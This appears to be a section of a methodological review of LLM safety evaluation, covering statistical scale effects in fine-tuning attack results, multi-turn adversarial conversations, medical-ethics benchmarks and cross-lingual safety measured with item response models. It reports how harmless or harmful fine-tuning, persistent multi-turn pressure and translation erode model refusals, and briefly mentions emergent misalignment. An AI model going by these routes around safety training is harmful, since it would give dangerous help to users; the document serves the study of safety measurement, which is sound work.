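At the unsafe end, Guo and colleagues compared training on 100 harmless examples with training on 5,000. They also compared ordinary training, which updates all the weights, with LoRA and with ASAM, a method that looks for solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The table gives the results for the standard Llama-3.1-8B. Before fine-tuning, it had an attack success rate of 6.2% on HEx-PHI and scored 68.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

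| Training method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| All weights with ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

With ordinary training, the attack success rate was about the same, or even slightly lower, after fifty times as much data. But the model trained on more data was far more damaged, and its MMLU score had fallen almost to the 25% expected from guessing. ASAM's apparent advantage over ordinary training also shrank from 12 points to less than 3, so someone who tested only after 5,000 examples would conclude that ASAM hardly matters.

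The usual compression near 0% can't explain this apparent floor effect. At a safety score of 25%, the slope of a Rasch item is still three quarters of its maximum. Converting to logits also doesn't restore the gap between the two methods, which shrinks from 0.58 to 0.13. One possibility is a false floor. A model that has lost much of its general ability may try to help with a harmful request but produce something useless, which the judge marks as safe. More damage could then raise the safety score. Another possibility is that this data had already weakened refusals about as much as it could, while general knowledge kept declining. MMLU scores can't distinguish between these explanations because MMLU doesn't measure safety.

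The amount of repair a model needs also indicates how deep the damage is. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on the smaller amount of harmless data, and with 50 after the larger amount. This suggests that the larger amount did deeper damage, although fewer examples might have been enough in either case.

*Safety Offset Learning* has results much closer to the floor. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained models on damaging examples alone and on mixtures of those examples with conversation summaries or math problems. The damaging examples alone and three of the mixtures produced attack success rates between 94% and 96%, which most readers would consider equal. The harm scores were 2.47 for the damaging examples alone and 2.43, 2.00 and 1.90 for the three mixtures. A clear refusal scores 1, and the most harmful of these models scored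 about 60% further above that than the least harmful.

A shared ceiling at the start can also hide differences. Guo and colleagues gave two versions of Llama-3.1 extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. Both began with an attack success rate of 0%, but after fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples, the first rose to 85.7% and the second to 59.6%. The second version may have lost less safety, or it may have started further above the highest level that HEx-PHI can measure. When the researchers started each reply with a refusal such as "I'm sorry", the rates fell to 34.9% and 2.1%. This widened the gap between the two versions from 1.4 logits to 3.2. If the added opening had made refusing easier by the same amount for both, the gap would have stayed at 1.4, so the version with more safety training seems to have kept more refusal behavior that the opening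 could bring out.

The ceiling can also make defenses look equally good. Alssum and colleagues compared ways of preserving safety while Llama-2 learned to solve math problems. On harmless data, the attack success rate was 0.5% with DER, which trains the model to keep matching its earlier responses to stored safety examples, and 0.9% with A-GEM, which blocks updates that would make the model worse on those examples. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the rates rose to 2.3% for DER and 16.6% for A-GEM. A third method, LwF, looked slightly worse than both on harmless data, at 2.7%. Its rate was still 2.7% when a tenth of the data was harmful, but rose to 55.6% when a fifth was. A developer who had tested only with harmless data could not have predicted how the methods would rank with harmful data.

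### Sudden change and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers had argued about a similar problem in tests of ability. As language models grew, some abilities seemed to appear abruptly at a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring often produced the jump. Suppose an answer has L words, the scorer accepts it only if every word is right, and the model gets each word right with probability p. If the words are independent, then

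chance of a correct answer = p^L

If a model gets each word right independently with probability p, its chance of getting a whole 20-word answer right is 1% when p is 80%, 12% when p is 90% and 82% when p is 99%. As p improves smoothly, the model's score on a test that requires every word to be right stays near zero and then rises sharply. A scorer that gave partial credit would show gradual progress.

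Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their general prediction error fell below a threshold, even with continuous measures. The scoring argument therefore explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them.

The first few words of a reply often decide whether it refuses. Guo and colleagues measured the gap between the strongest refusal word and the strongest compliance word at the start of the reply. Before fine-tuning, the refusal word was ahead in the model's final layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal was still present, but the compliance signal was stronger. If the model always picks the most likely word, a small change in this gap can turn a refusal into compliance.

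How sudden the overall decline looks depends on how much refusal's lead over compliance varies across prompts. If the lead is about the same on every prompt, a steady drift flips nearly all of them to compliance together, and the safety score collapses. If it varies widely, the same drift flips only a few prompts at a time. These differences in lead have the same effect as differences in item difficulty, but at the level of individual words.

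A continuous score doesn't fully remove the problem. The reward model in the Qwen3 run gave numbers instead of labels, and its average still collapsed after a mild initial decline. But if it scores refusals high and harmful answers low, the average will fall abruptly whenever many replies switch from one to the other at once, because a continuous score removes the threshold in the scoring but not the threshold in the model's choice of words. The two stages also didn't appear in every run. Llama-3.1's safety declined in two stages on Dolly but more evenly on Alpaca, another set of harmless instructions.

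Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory in which safety loss starts slowly and accelerates without any jump. They measure the loss by how far the model's probabilities for its replies have moved from those of the original. At first, fine-tuning on an unrelated task pushes the weights in directions that barely affect refusals. The curvature of the training problem then bends the path toward sensitive directions, so the distance moved along them grows at least in proportion to the square of training time, t². The loss grows with the square of that distance, so

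safety loss ≥ constant × t⁴

If the loss grows as t⁴, only a sixteenth of it has happened halfway through. The curve is smooth but would look like little change followed by a sudden collapse. The fourth root of the same loss grows in a straight line, so the apparent collapse depends on the scale used.

The measurements only partly fit this theory. The Qwen3 score did fall slowly at first, but in the same run the weights moved fastest toward known harmful directions at the beginning and slowed as the score collapsed. Springer and colleagues' result also applies only to the early part of training, while the model is still close to the original. In the runs by Cao and colleagues, much of the damage had occurred by step 25. They used a peak learning rate forty times that of the Qwen3 run, so any slow start may have ended before their first measurement.

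### Evidence from inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal states can show gradual change before its replies switch from refusing to complying. Cao and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal states. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions, taking readings at the end of the request and at the last position before the reply.

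At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had before fine-tuning, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, the probe retained a median of 38% of its original separation in the models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the distinction weakened later, where the model starts its answer.

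To avoid a ceiling effect, the researchers evaluated probes by the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread within the two groups. This measure has no upper limit. A more common measure is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Just before the reply, this chance stayed at 98% or higher in every fine-tuned model, so by that measure almost nothing had changed. If the scores follow bell curves and the researchers' measure falls from 10 to 3.8, a loss of 62%, the ranking measure drops only from 100% to 99.6%.

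Across all 138 models, those that lost more separation also had larger rises in attack success (a rank correlation of −0.87 between the separation retained and the rise). The relation was graded, with no clear split between intact and broken models. During training, the probe typically retained 50% of its separation after 25 steps and 45% at the end, so nine tenths of the internal loss came in the first eighth of the run. By then, the attack success rate had made 41% of its total rise measured in percentage points, but about two thirds measured in logits. The percentage scale therefore accounts for some of the apparent delay between the internal change and the change in behavior.

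Some of the internal change is unrelated to safety. A control probe for the length of the request also lost separation just before the reply, retaining 58% of it in the models with weakened refusals and 72% in the others. Probes also can't show whether the model uses the information they detect. To test cause more directly, Guo and colleagues copied the undamaged model's final-layer state into the damaged model at the start of the reply, which recovered 97% of the lost refusal margin. They made this comparison only before and after training, though, so it doesn't show how quickly the margin changed.

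Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report a change that does appear sudden inside the model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, they trained models on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and the models began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Partway through training, the direction of the learned change in the weights turned abruptly, and behavior also changed suddenly. Measuring that direction requires no test prompts or judge, so a floor, a ceiling or an all-or-nothing scoring rule could not have produced the turn.

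Harmful data consistently pushes a model toward bad behavior during training, but harmless data may work differently. To find out whether refusals also disappear abruptly under harmless training, researchers would need to measure the refusal margin after each of the first 25 or so steps, preferably with a low learning rate.

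## Conversations of up to 101 turns

In long conversations, safety scores tend to fall quickly at first and then more slowly. A test's floor alone can produce this pattern. In the second half of the worked example, the score flattened out even though the model kept losing one logit per step.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) has the longest conversations. It tested three open-weight chat models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Every conversation began with one of two harmful requests, either for medical advice that should come from a clinician or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled each reply safe or unsafe.

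Salmani and Lewis count depth in messages. The opening request is depth 0 and the model's replies fall on odd depths, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st. Up to depth 11, they built complete trees, with two replies to the opening request, two user messages answering each reply, and so on. Each tree ends in 2,048 replies, and they built ten trees for each model and request. For greater depths, they ran 2,500 single-path conversations to depth 101 for each model and request, because a tree doubles in size with every message.

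Across the six combinations of model and request, the safety score was 85% to 100% on the first reply, 38% to 61% at depth 11 and 15% to 44% at depth 101.

### The slowdown in logits

On the medical request, GPT-OSS's score fell from 90% at depth 1 to 46% at depth 11 and 28% at depth 101. It lost 4.4 percentage points per message up to depth 11 and 0.2 points per message after that. In logits, the scores are 2.20, −0.16 and −0.94, so it lost 0.24 per message and then 0.009. The decline became 22 times slower in percentage points and 27 times slower in logits.

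The floor alone can't explain the slowdown. If GPT-OSS had kept losing 0.24 logits per message, its score would have been about 7% by depth 21, but it was still 28% at depth 101. Gemma's decline on the same request slowed by a factor of 18 when measured in percentage points and 16 when measured in logits.

| Model and request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Logits lost per message, depth 1 to 11 | Logits lost per message, depth 11 to 101 |
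|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% | 0.24 | 0.009 |
| Gemma, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.014 |
| Llama, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% | at least 0.21 | 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% | at least 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Llama, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% | at least 0.14 | 0.008 |
| Gemma, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% | at least 0.17 | 0.007 |

Four of the six series start at 100%, which has no finite logit. Each first score is based on only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees. (The results for long conversations show the same six starting scores, so Salmani and Lewis probably carried them over.) If all 20 replies were safe, the true rate could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence, or 1.8 logits. The "at least" figures in the table use this cautious starting point, and even then all four declines slowed by a factor of 18 or more.

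The size of the early loss in these four series is unknown. If Llama's true rate on the first medical reply was 86%, it lost 2.1 logits by depth 11; if the rate was 99.9%, it lost 7.2. Nobody can tell from these data whether Llama lost more than GPT-OSS in the first ten messages, or whether Llama's rate fell faster with the medical request than with the weapons request. The start of the decline is also uncertain. Salmani and Lewis place it around depth 3 or 4, but a model whose true rate had already fallen from 99.9% to 97%, a loss of 3.4 logits, would still give 20 safe replies out of 20 more than half the time.

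The two series that start below 100% also rest on 20 first replies. The true starting rate could be as low as 72% for GPT-OSS and 66% for Gemma. The slowdown would still be about thirteenfold for GPT-OSS and eightfold for Gemma, so it doesn't depend on the exact starting score.

A judge that misses some unsafe replies would create a false floor. Gemma's score reached 15% on the medical request, so the floor there can't be much higher than that unless the judge's errors differ between models. With a floor at 14%, Gemma's corrected rate of loss would still slow greatly, from 0.25 to 0.04 logits per message.

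Llama Guard also labeled the simulated user's messages, and the share labeled safe generally rose, staying near or above half for much of the time after depths 30 to 40. Salmani and Lewis point out that the model's replies kept getting worse anyway, so more openly harmful requests can't have caused the decline. However, milder requests are probably easier to answer safely, which would raise the safety score. The model's safety may therefore have declined more in later turns than its scores suggest.

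Easier user messages could account for part of the slowdown but hardly all of it. GPT-OSS lost 0.8 logits between depths 11 and 101. If the messages became 2 logits easier, the model's latent safety level fell by 2.8 logits, or 0.03 per message, which is only an eighth of the early rate. For the decline to have continued at the early rate, the messages would have had to become about 20 logits easier. Salmani and Lewis also caution that a message classified as safe may serve the same harmful goal in indirect wording.

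The study used only two opening requests, so it can show that a slowdown occurs but not how common it is. The models are small by current standards, and each was attacked only by a copy of itself, which may run out of new approaches sooner than a determined person would. All the labels come from one automatic judge, and Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the increasingly adversarial context may influence its verdicts. Developers' multi-turn tests of frontier models don't supply the missing evidence, because developers usually publish one verdict per conversation instead of a score for each turn.

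### Fragile and sturdy conversations

The decline in an average safety score can also slow without any single conversation becoming more resistant, because some conversations fail more easily than others. Those conversations fail early, and later changes in the average then depend mostly on the more resistant ones.

The standard way to describe this comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to nine language models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight follow-ups pressing them to change their answer. If T is the turn of the first wrong answer, the hazard at turn t is the chance of failing at that turn for a conversation that has not failed before:

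h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

The share of conversations with no failure through turn t is the product of the chances of getting past each turn:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a cumulative score for 17 models on medical questions. Once a model switches to a wrong answer, it counts as having failed on all later turns. S(t), the share that has not failed by turn t, flattens even when the chance of failing is the same at every turn. If that chance is 20%, the share goes from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%, with falls of 16, 13 and 10 points. The falls also shrink in logits, from 0.81 to 0.53 to 0.41, but the natural logarithm of S(t) drops by the same 0.22 at every turn, so it is the right transformation here.

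Now suppose that 60 of 100 conversations are fragile, with a constant 30% chance of a first unsafe reply each time the model answers, and 40 are sturdy, with a constant 1% chance.

| Reply | Fragile, no failure yet | Sturdy, no failure yet | All, no failure yet | Hazard at this reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0 | 39.6 | 81.6 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 29.4 | 39.2 | 68.6 | 15.9% |
| 6 | 7.1 | 37.7 | 44.7 | 7.1% |
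| 11 | 1.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 2.3% |
| 21 | 0.0 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 1.0% |
| 51 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 1.0% |

The overall hazard drops from 18% to 1% because the fragile conversations have already failed and are no longer counted among those at risk. An analyst who assumed that all conversations were alike would wrongly conclude that the model becomes more resistant as the user keeps trying.

Salmani and Lewis scored every reply, including those after a first unsafe one, so a conversation can recover. Sorting can still slow the decline in the average score. In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, all start at a latent level of θ = 3, and every item has b = 0. The 60 fragile conversations lose 1 logit per reply, and the 40 sturdy ones lose 0.05. The expected safety score is 95% on the first reply, 45% on the sixth and 25% on the 51st, close to GPT-OSS's 90%, 46% and 28%. Each conversation declines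 at a constant rate in logits, and only the decline in the average slows. So although the logit calculation for GPT-OSS rules out the floor as the sole cause of the slowdown, it can't rule out a mixture of fragile and sturdy conversations.

Knowing when each conversation first failed would not be enough to separate a mixture from a real slowdown. A single type of conversation whose hazard truly fell from 18% to 1% would produce exactly the same failure times as the mixture in the table. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more detailed model, used to study when AI agents first make a claim that ends an episode of up to 20 steps:

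ln(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + Xβ

Here α_t is a separate baseline for each step, and X contains the experimental condition and the model family. The model can adjust for recorded differences between conversations. Unrecorded differences still affect α_t, which would fall over time in the mixture even though no conversation's risk had changed.

Measuring the same conversation repeatedly would settle whether the slowdown is real. A tester could stop a conversation after the sixth reply, generate the next exchange 50 times, and use the share of safe replies to estimate the conversation's safety level at that point. Repeating this at the 20th and 40th replies would produce a curve for each conversation. If the slowdown comes from mixing conversations that decline at different rates, the individual curves will be straight in logits but have different slopes. If the slowdown is real, the individual curves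 will flatten too.

The trees that Salmani and Lewis built already contain some of this information, since each first reply has 1,024 descendants at depth 11. If some branches are almost entirely unsafe and others almost entirely safe, a mixture is likely. But their published results average over all branches.

Branches could also differ because of something that happened earlier in the conversation. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's concession stays in the conversation and makes further compliance more likely. To test this, a tester could replace an early unsafe reply with a refusal, continue the conversation, and see whether the later replies are safer.

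Sorting may also explain a surprising result from Li and colleagues. A sudden change of subject between two user messages sharply raised the hazard, but a large total change over the conversation lowered it. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt in conversations that survive several shifts. But a conversation that gets through many abrupt changes without a failure was probably less likely to fail from the start, which would lower the hazard even without adaptation.

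### Two medical tests with three turns

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) includes enough detail to check for sorting. Its simulated patients describe a serious illness, say they intend to treat themselves, and ask for medication advice. They then pursue the same goal with two differently worded follow-up questions, for example by asking what other people take. The researchers fixed all the questions in advance and gave the same 500 scenarios to eight models, for 4,000 conversations in total.

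The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% on the first turn, 63.0% on the second and 53.1% on the third. A ceiling or floor can't produce this rise and fall, because every increasing scale preserves the direction of a change. A mixture of conversations that stay unsafe once they fail can't produce it either. Between the second and third turns, 651 conversations stopped being unsafe and 252 became unsafe.

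First failures nevertheless slowed dramatically. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply, 53.7% became unsafe on the second turn. Of the 1,092 that were safe on both turns, only 12.0% became unsafe on the third. (Jamil and Schmitt have a middle category for partial disclosures, which count as neither safe nor unsafe here.)

Some of that drop comes from a change in the mix of models. Grok 4.3 and the two Claude models make up 42% of the conversations with a safe first reply, but 67% of those still safe after the second. If each model had kept its second-turn failure rate, the changed mix alone would have lowered the overall rate from 53.7% to 42.9%, about a quarter of the drop to 12.0%.

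The rest could come from differences between scenarios, from easier questions on the third turn, or from models that become more resistant after refusing twice. Earlier replies strongly predicted later ones. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, 66% of those that were unsafe on the second turn were unsafe again on the third. Since all eight models answered the same scenarios, a researcher could check whether certain scenarios tend to produce unsafe replies across models, which would point to differences between scenarios.

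The third-turn improvement also depended on the type of question. Among conversations with a safe first reply, the unsafe rate fell from 79.9% on the second turn to 52.8% on the third for questions about what other people do, and from 75.5% to 48.4% for questions framed as educational. It rose from 34.3% to 40.3% for direct questions about dose or frequency. The seven question types were about equally common on both turns, so a different mix of types can't explain the overall improvement. Judge error is also unlikely to explain changes this large, since the automatic judge agreed with two physicians' final labels on 94.3% of a sample of 1,200 replies.

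*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like a more ordinary slowdown in the decline of safety. The researchers gave 22 models 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese, each meant to lead the model into violating medical ethics. Two language models rated every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median rating was about 9.5 on the first turn, 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. The average drop was 0.75 standard deviations from the first turn to the second and 0.24 from the second to the third.

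The floor is unlikely to explain the smaller second drop, because 5.5 is the midpoint of the scale. Roughly converting each median to logits, based on its position between 1 and 10, gives drops of 2.4 and 0.5 logits, so the second drop is still much smaller.

The bigger problem is that the requests become more harmful from turn to turn. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the user starts with a harmless academic question, moves to an ambiguous creative one, and finally asks for something plainly harmful. A rating of 9.5 on a harmless question is little evidence of the model's safety. The drop from 9.5 to 6.5 combines any loss of safety with an increase in item difficulty, as happens when the benchmark changes between two model releases. The second drop may be smaller only because the difficulty increased less. Asking the final question at the start of a new conversation would separate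 the two effects. TAF-MED has less of this problem because its users state their dangerous intention in the first message.

The overall median of 5.5 also combines very different models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 on all three turns, while several models specialized for medicine fell below 4 by the third.

### One slope for each model

Some benchmarks reduce a whole decline to a single number. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, do this in KIDBench, a test of how language models talk to children aged 7 to 11. Another model plays a child who asks five questions in a row. A judge gives each reply a score from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including safety, emotional support and suitability for the child's age, and Q is the average of the five. The researchers fit a straight line to the scores over turns t = 1 to 5:

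Q = β₀ + β₁t + u + noise

The term u lets each conversation have its own starting level. The degradation slope is −β₁, so a slope of 0.2 means the score falls by 0.2 points per turn.

With five equally spaced turns, the slope β₁ is (−2Q₁ − Q₂ + Q₄ + 2Q₅)/10. The third turn does not affect it, and very different declines can have the same slope.

| Course of the decline | Scores on turns 1 to 5 | Degradation slope | Largest drop from turn 1 |
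|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5, 4.8, 4.6, 4.4, 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Early drop, then stable | 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Stable, then late drop | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Drop and recovery | 5, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 0 | 2 |

Arif and colleagues also report the largest drop from the first reply. This measure detects the drop and recovery, but it gives the same value for an early drop and a late one. It also tends to be positive by chance, since the lowest of four later scores will usually be below the first even when quality isn't changing.

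A single slope would have been especially misleading for the conversations with GPT-OSS. A straight line from depth 1 to depth 101 falls by 0.62 percentage points per message, which is a seventh of the actual early rate and three times the later rate.

The ceiling also affects the slopes in KIDBench. When the instructions stated the child's age, many models scored close to 5 on single questions, and many of their slopes in the five-turn conversations were at or near zero. Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B had a slope of 0.000 in six of ten subject areas, most likely because every reply in those areas got full marks. On sexual content and boundaries, its slope was 0.238, about the same as that of the much weaker Qwen-3-8B (0.236). The larger model's average slope across all ten areas was only 0.030, which makes it look stable everywhere. The 0.238 is uncertain because each area has only ten conversations,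 and the zeros don't show whether the model would have held up under harder questions.

Arif and colleagues conclude that stating the child's age raises scores without significantly changing the rate of degradation. The ceiling makes this comparison hard to interpret, because a score that starts near 5 has less room to rise than one that starts near 3. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose by 0.041 points per turn when the instructions left out the child's age and fell by 0.031 when they included it. Part of that difference may come from the higher starting score.

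The KIDBench slope measures more than the safety score does. Arif and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, with no general increase in harmful content. A model that started to answer every question with a curt refusal would get a worse slope on KIDBench, but its safety score on harmful requests would rise.

At the other end of the scale, weak models can look stable because their scores have little room to fall. Guo and colleagues tested whether models would keep answering "none of the above" when a user suggested one wrong answer after another. The larger models' scores fell the most from their level when all the options were shown at once. Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller models already scoring close to chance.

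## The same models tested in ten languages

Equal losses in safety can look unequal when models start from different scores, as they did for the two schooling groups in the dementia example. Suppose that translating a set of harmful requests from English into Bengali lowers every model's safety score by one logit. A model that scores 97.7% in English (3.75 logits) drops to 94.0% (2.75 logits), while a model that scores 72% (0.94 logits) drops to 49% (−0.06 logits). The first model loses 4 percentage points and the second loses 23, so comparing the raw percentages makes the first look robust across languages and the second look fragile.

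Counting unsafe replies could lead to the opposite conclusion. The unsafe rate rises from 2.3% to 6.0% for the first model, a factor of 2.6, and from 28% to 51% for the second, a factor of 1.8. Depending on the measure, translation reduces safety more in the second model, more in the first, or equally in both.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe rates from 2.3% to 28.1% for 61 model configurations tested in ten languages. The two starting scores are close to the best and worst of these results.

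### Which differences a change of scale can remove

In statistics, an interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, for instance when translation lowers one model's safety more than another's. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained why many interactions are weak evidence about the quantity a test is meant to measure.

In Loftus's hypothetical memory experiment, people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall is better overall in the first condition and drops further in the second, so a researcher would probably report that people forget faster in the second. But researchers care about recall mainly as a sign of how much good information is left in memory, and the experiment doesn't show how the two are related. Loftus drew four increasing curves that could relate them. With two of the curves, information also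 declined faster in the second condition. With one, it declined equally in both, and with the other, it declined faster in the first.

Some patterns hold under every such change of scale. Suppose one model's safety score drops from 95% in English to 90% in Bengali while another's rises from 60% to 70%. No increasing transformation can turn a rise into a fall, so translation affects these two models differently on any scale. The same is true if one model is safer than another in English but less safe in Bengali. Loftus calls these crossover interactions, because the lines on a chart cross. The crossing may only be visible when the chart is drawn a certain way. In the example above, the lines cross if the chart has models on the horizontal axis and a line for each language, but not if it has languages on the axis and a line for each model.

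Tables with at least three models and three languages allow a further test, called double cancellation. Here are numbers from one of Loftus's examples, relabeled as safety scores.

| | Language a | Language b | Language c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model r | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Model q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Model p | 10% | 35% | 55% |

There is no crossover here, since the models rank in the same order in every language and the languages rank in the same order for every model. Suppose that on some scale each score is the sum of a model's level and a language's effect. Model r scores higher in language b than model q does in c (70% against 65%), so r + b > q + c. Model q scores higher in a than model p does in b (45% against 35%), so q + a > p + b. Adding the two inequalities and canceling q and b gives r + a > p + c. But the table has 50% for r in a and 55% for p in c, so no such scale exists.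 If the 55% were 40%, the contradiction would disappear, and a suitable transformation could remove the interaction.

If one model scores 100% in both languages while another scores lower in the second, the interaction is strictly nonremovable, because no transformation can make equal scores unequal. But scores at the ceiling are weak evidence that a model is equally safe in both languages. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) therefore puts such cases in a separate "borderline" category. Of the 66 significant interactions it classified from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, only four were clearly nonremovable.

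Linear models gave false positives on the dementia tests. *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (2022), by Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, shows that they also find false interactions in yes-or-no outcomes when the rates are far from 50%. The paper cites an analysis of major depression in which genetic risk seemed to matter more for people who had experienced trauma. The interaction was significant in a linear model, but the lines for the two groups were parallel in log-odds. Embretson's *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs* (1996) makes a similar point about total test scores.

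Parallel lines in logits don't prove that the effect is equal on other scales. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore suggest trying several plausible transformations, or matching groups so that they start at the same score. For safety tests, matching would mean comparing models with equal English scores, because the model that scores lower in another language has then lost more on every scale.

### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

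Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts, most of them harmful, with translations into nine other languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, none of them among today's strongest. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing 1.9 million replies in total, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the replies were safe.

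The researchers then fitted an extended two-parameter model. For prompt i, model j and language L, the chance of a safe reply is

P = σ(aᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (bᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

- θⱼ is the model's general safety level, with English as the reference.
- δⱼL is the model's own adjustment in language L, which is negative if it is less safe there.
- bᵢ is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- γL is the overall difficulty of the language, the same for every model and prompt.
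- τᵢL is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language.
- aᵢ is the prompt's discrimination, the same in every language.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so a model with θ = 3 has a 95% chance of replying safely to a prompt with b = 0 and a = 1. In a language with γ = 0.5, the chance drops to 92%. If the prompt is also unusually hard in that language, with τ = 2, the chance drops to 62%. If the model also has a weakness there, with δ = −0.5, the chance drops to 50%, and the raw score shows only this final figure.

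The one-logit handicap from the opening example corresponds to γ = 1 when a = 1. In the fitted model, the average discrimination a was 2.72, so one unit of γ corresponds to a handicap of about 2.7 logits on a typical prompt.

The formula alone can't separate the effect of the language from the effects of the prompts. If γ for Bengali goes up by 1 and τ for every Bengali prompt goes down by 1, all the probabilities stay the same. To set the scale, Zhang and colleagues looked for anchor prompts, which are about equally hard in every language after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty. If τ is close to zero for these prompts, any general shift in their difficulty comes from the language.

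They first kept only prompts with between 5% and 95% safe replies, because a prompt near the floor or ceiling can look stable for that reason alone. From these, they chose as anchors the 40 prompts whose fitted curves differed least between English and the other languages. When they tried a standard selection method without the 5–95% filter, the anchors covered so little of the difficulty range that the estimates of γ and the average τ were almost perfectly correlated (0.94 in absolute value). In the final model, which also assumed in advance that most values of τ were near zero, the correlation was only 0.08.

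Choosing anchors by how stable they look is somewhat circular. The researchers therefore tested the method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had shifted. When half the prompts had shifted in a pattern like the real data's, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong, compared with 50% for a random choice. When half had shifted, all in the same direction, 60% were wrong, because the method counted the shift as part of the language's overall difficulty.

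Anchors leave a second ambiguity. Adding 1 to γ for Bengali and 1 to every model's δ in Bengali changes no probability either. The claims "Bengali is harder" and "all the models are less safe in Bengali" therefore fit the data equally well, and the split between them depends on the assumptions used in the fit. Differences in δ between models are unaffected.

### Models that are least safe in English

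For 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe rate of the ten languages. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. If each language affected all models equally, the languages would rank in the same order for every model, whatever the scale. The order differs, so part of the difference between models must be real. The raw rates show this without an item response model.

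Here are the scores for Grok in the languages where it was least and most safe.

| Grok configurations | English | Bengali | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 64.6% | 81.2% | 16.6 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 90.0% | 93.2% | 3.2 | 0.42 |

Both versions are safer in Bengali on every scale, but it is less clear whether reasoning narrows the gap. The gap without reasoning is five times as large as the gap with reasoning in points but only twice as large in logits, and another increasing scale could make them equal.

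Grok may refuse in other languages because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of this, such as replies asking for a translation. It found them in 4% of Javanese replies and under 2% of Swahili and Bengali ones. With those replies and blocked requests excluded, the unsafe rate was 22.3% in English, compared with 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali.

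The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek. Its four configurations are one model at different settings, and its unsafe rate was only about 3%, so a few prompts could determine which language was least safe. On a second benchmark, XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but those 22 included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than on the first benchmark. The reversal therefore appears on both benchmarks, although which models show it seems to depend partly on the prompts.

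### Prompts that change in translation

Results for individual prompts give some support to the familiar concern about less widely used languages. Of the 275 non-anchor prompts, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili had extra difficulty larger than the language's overall effect, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

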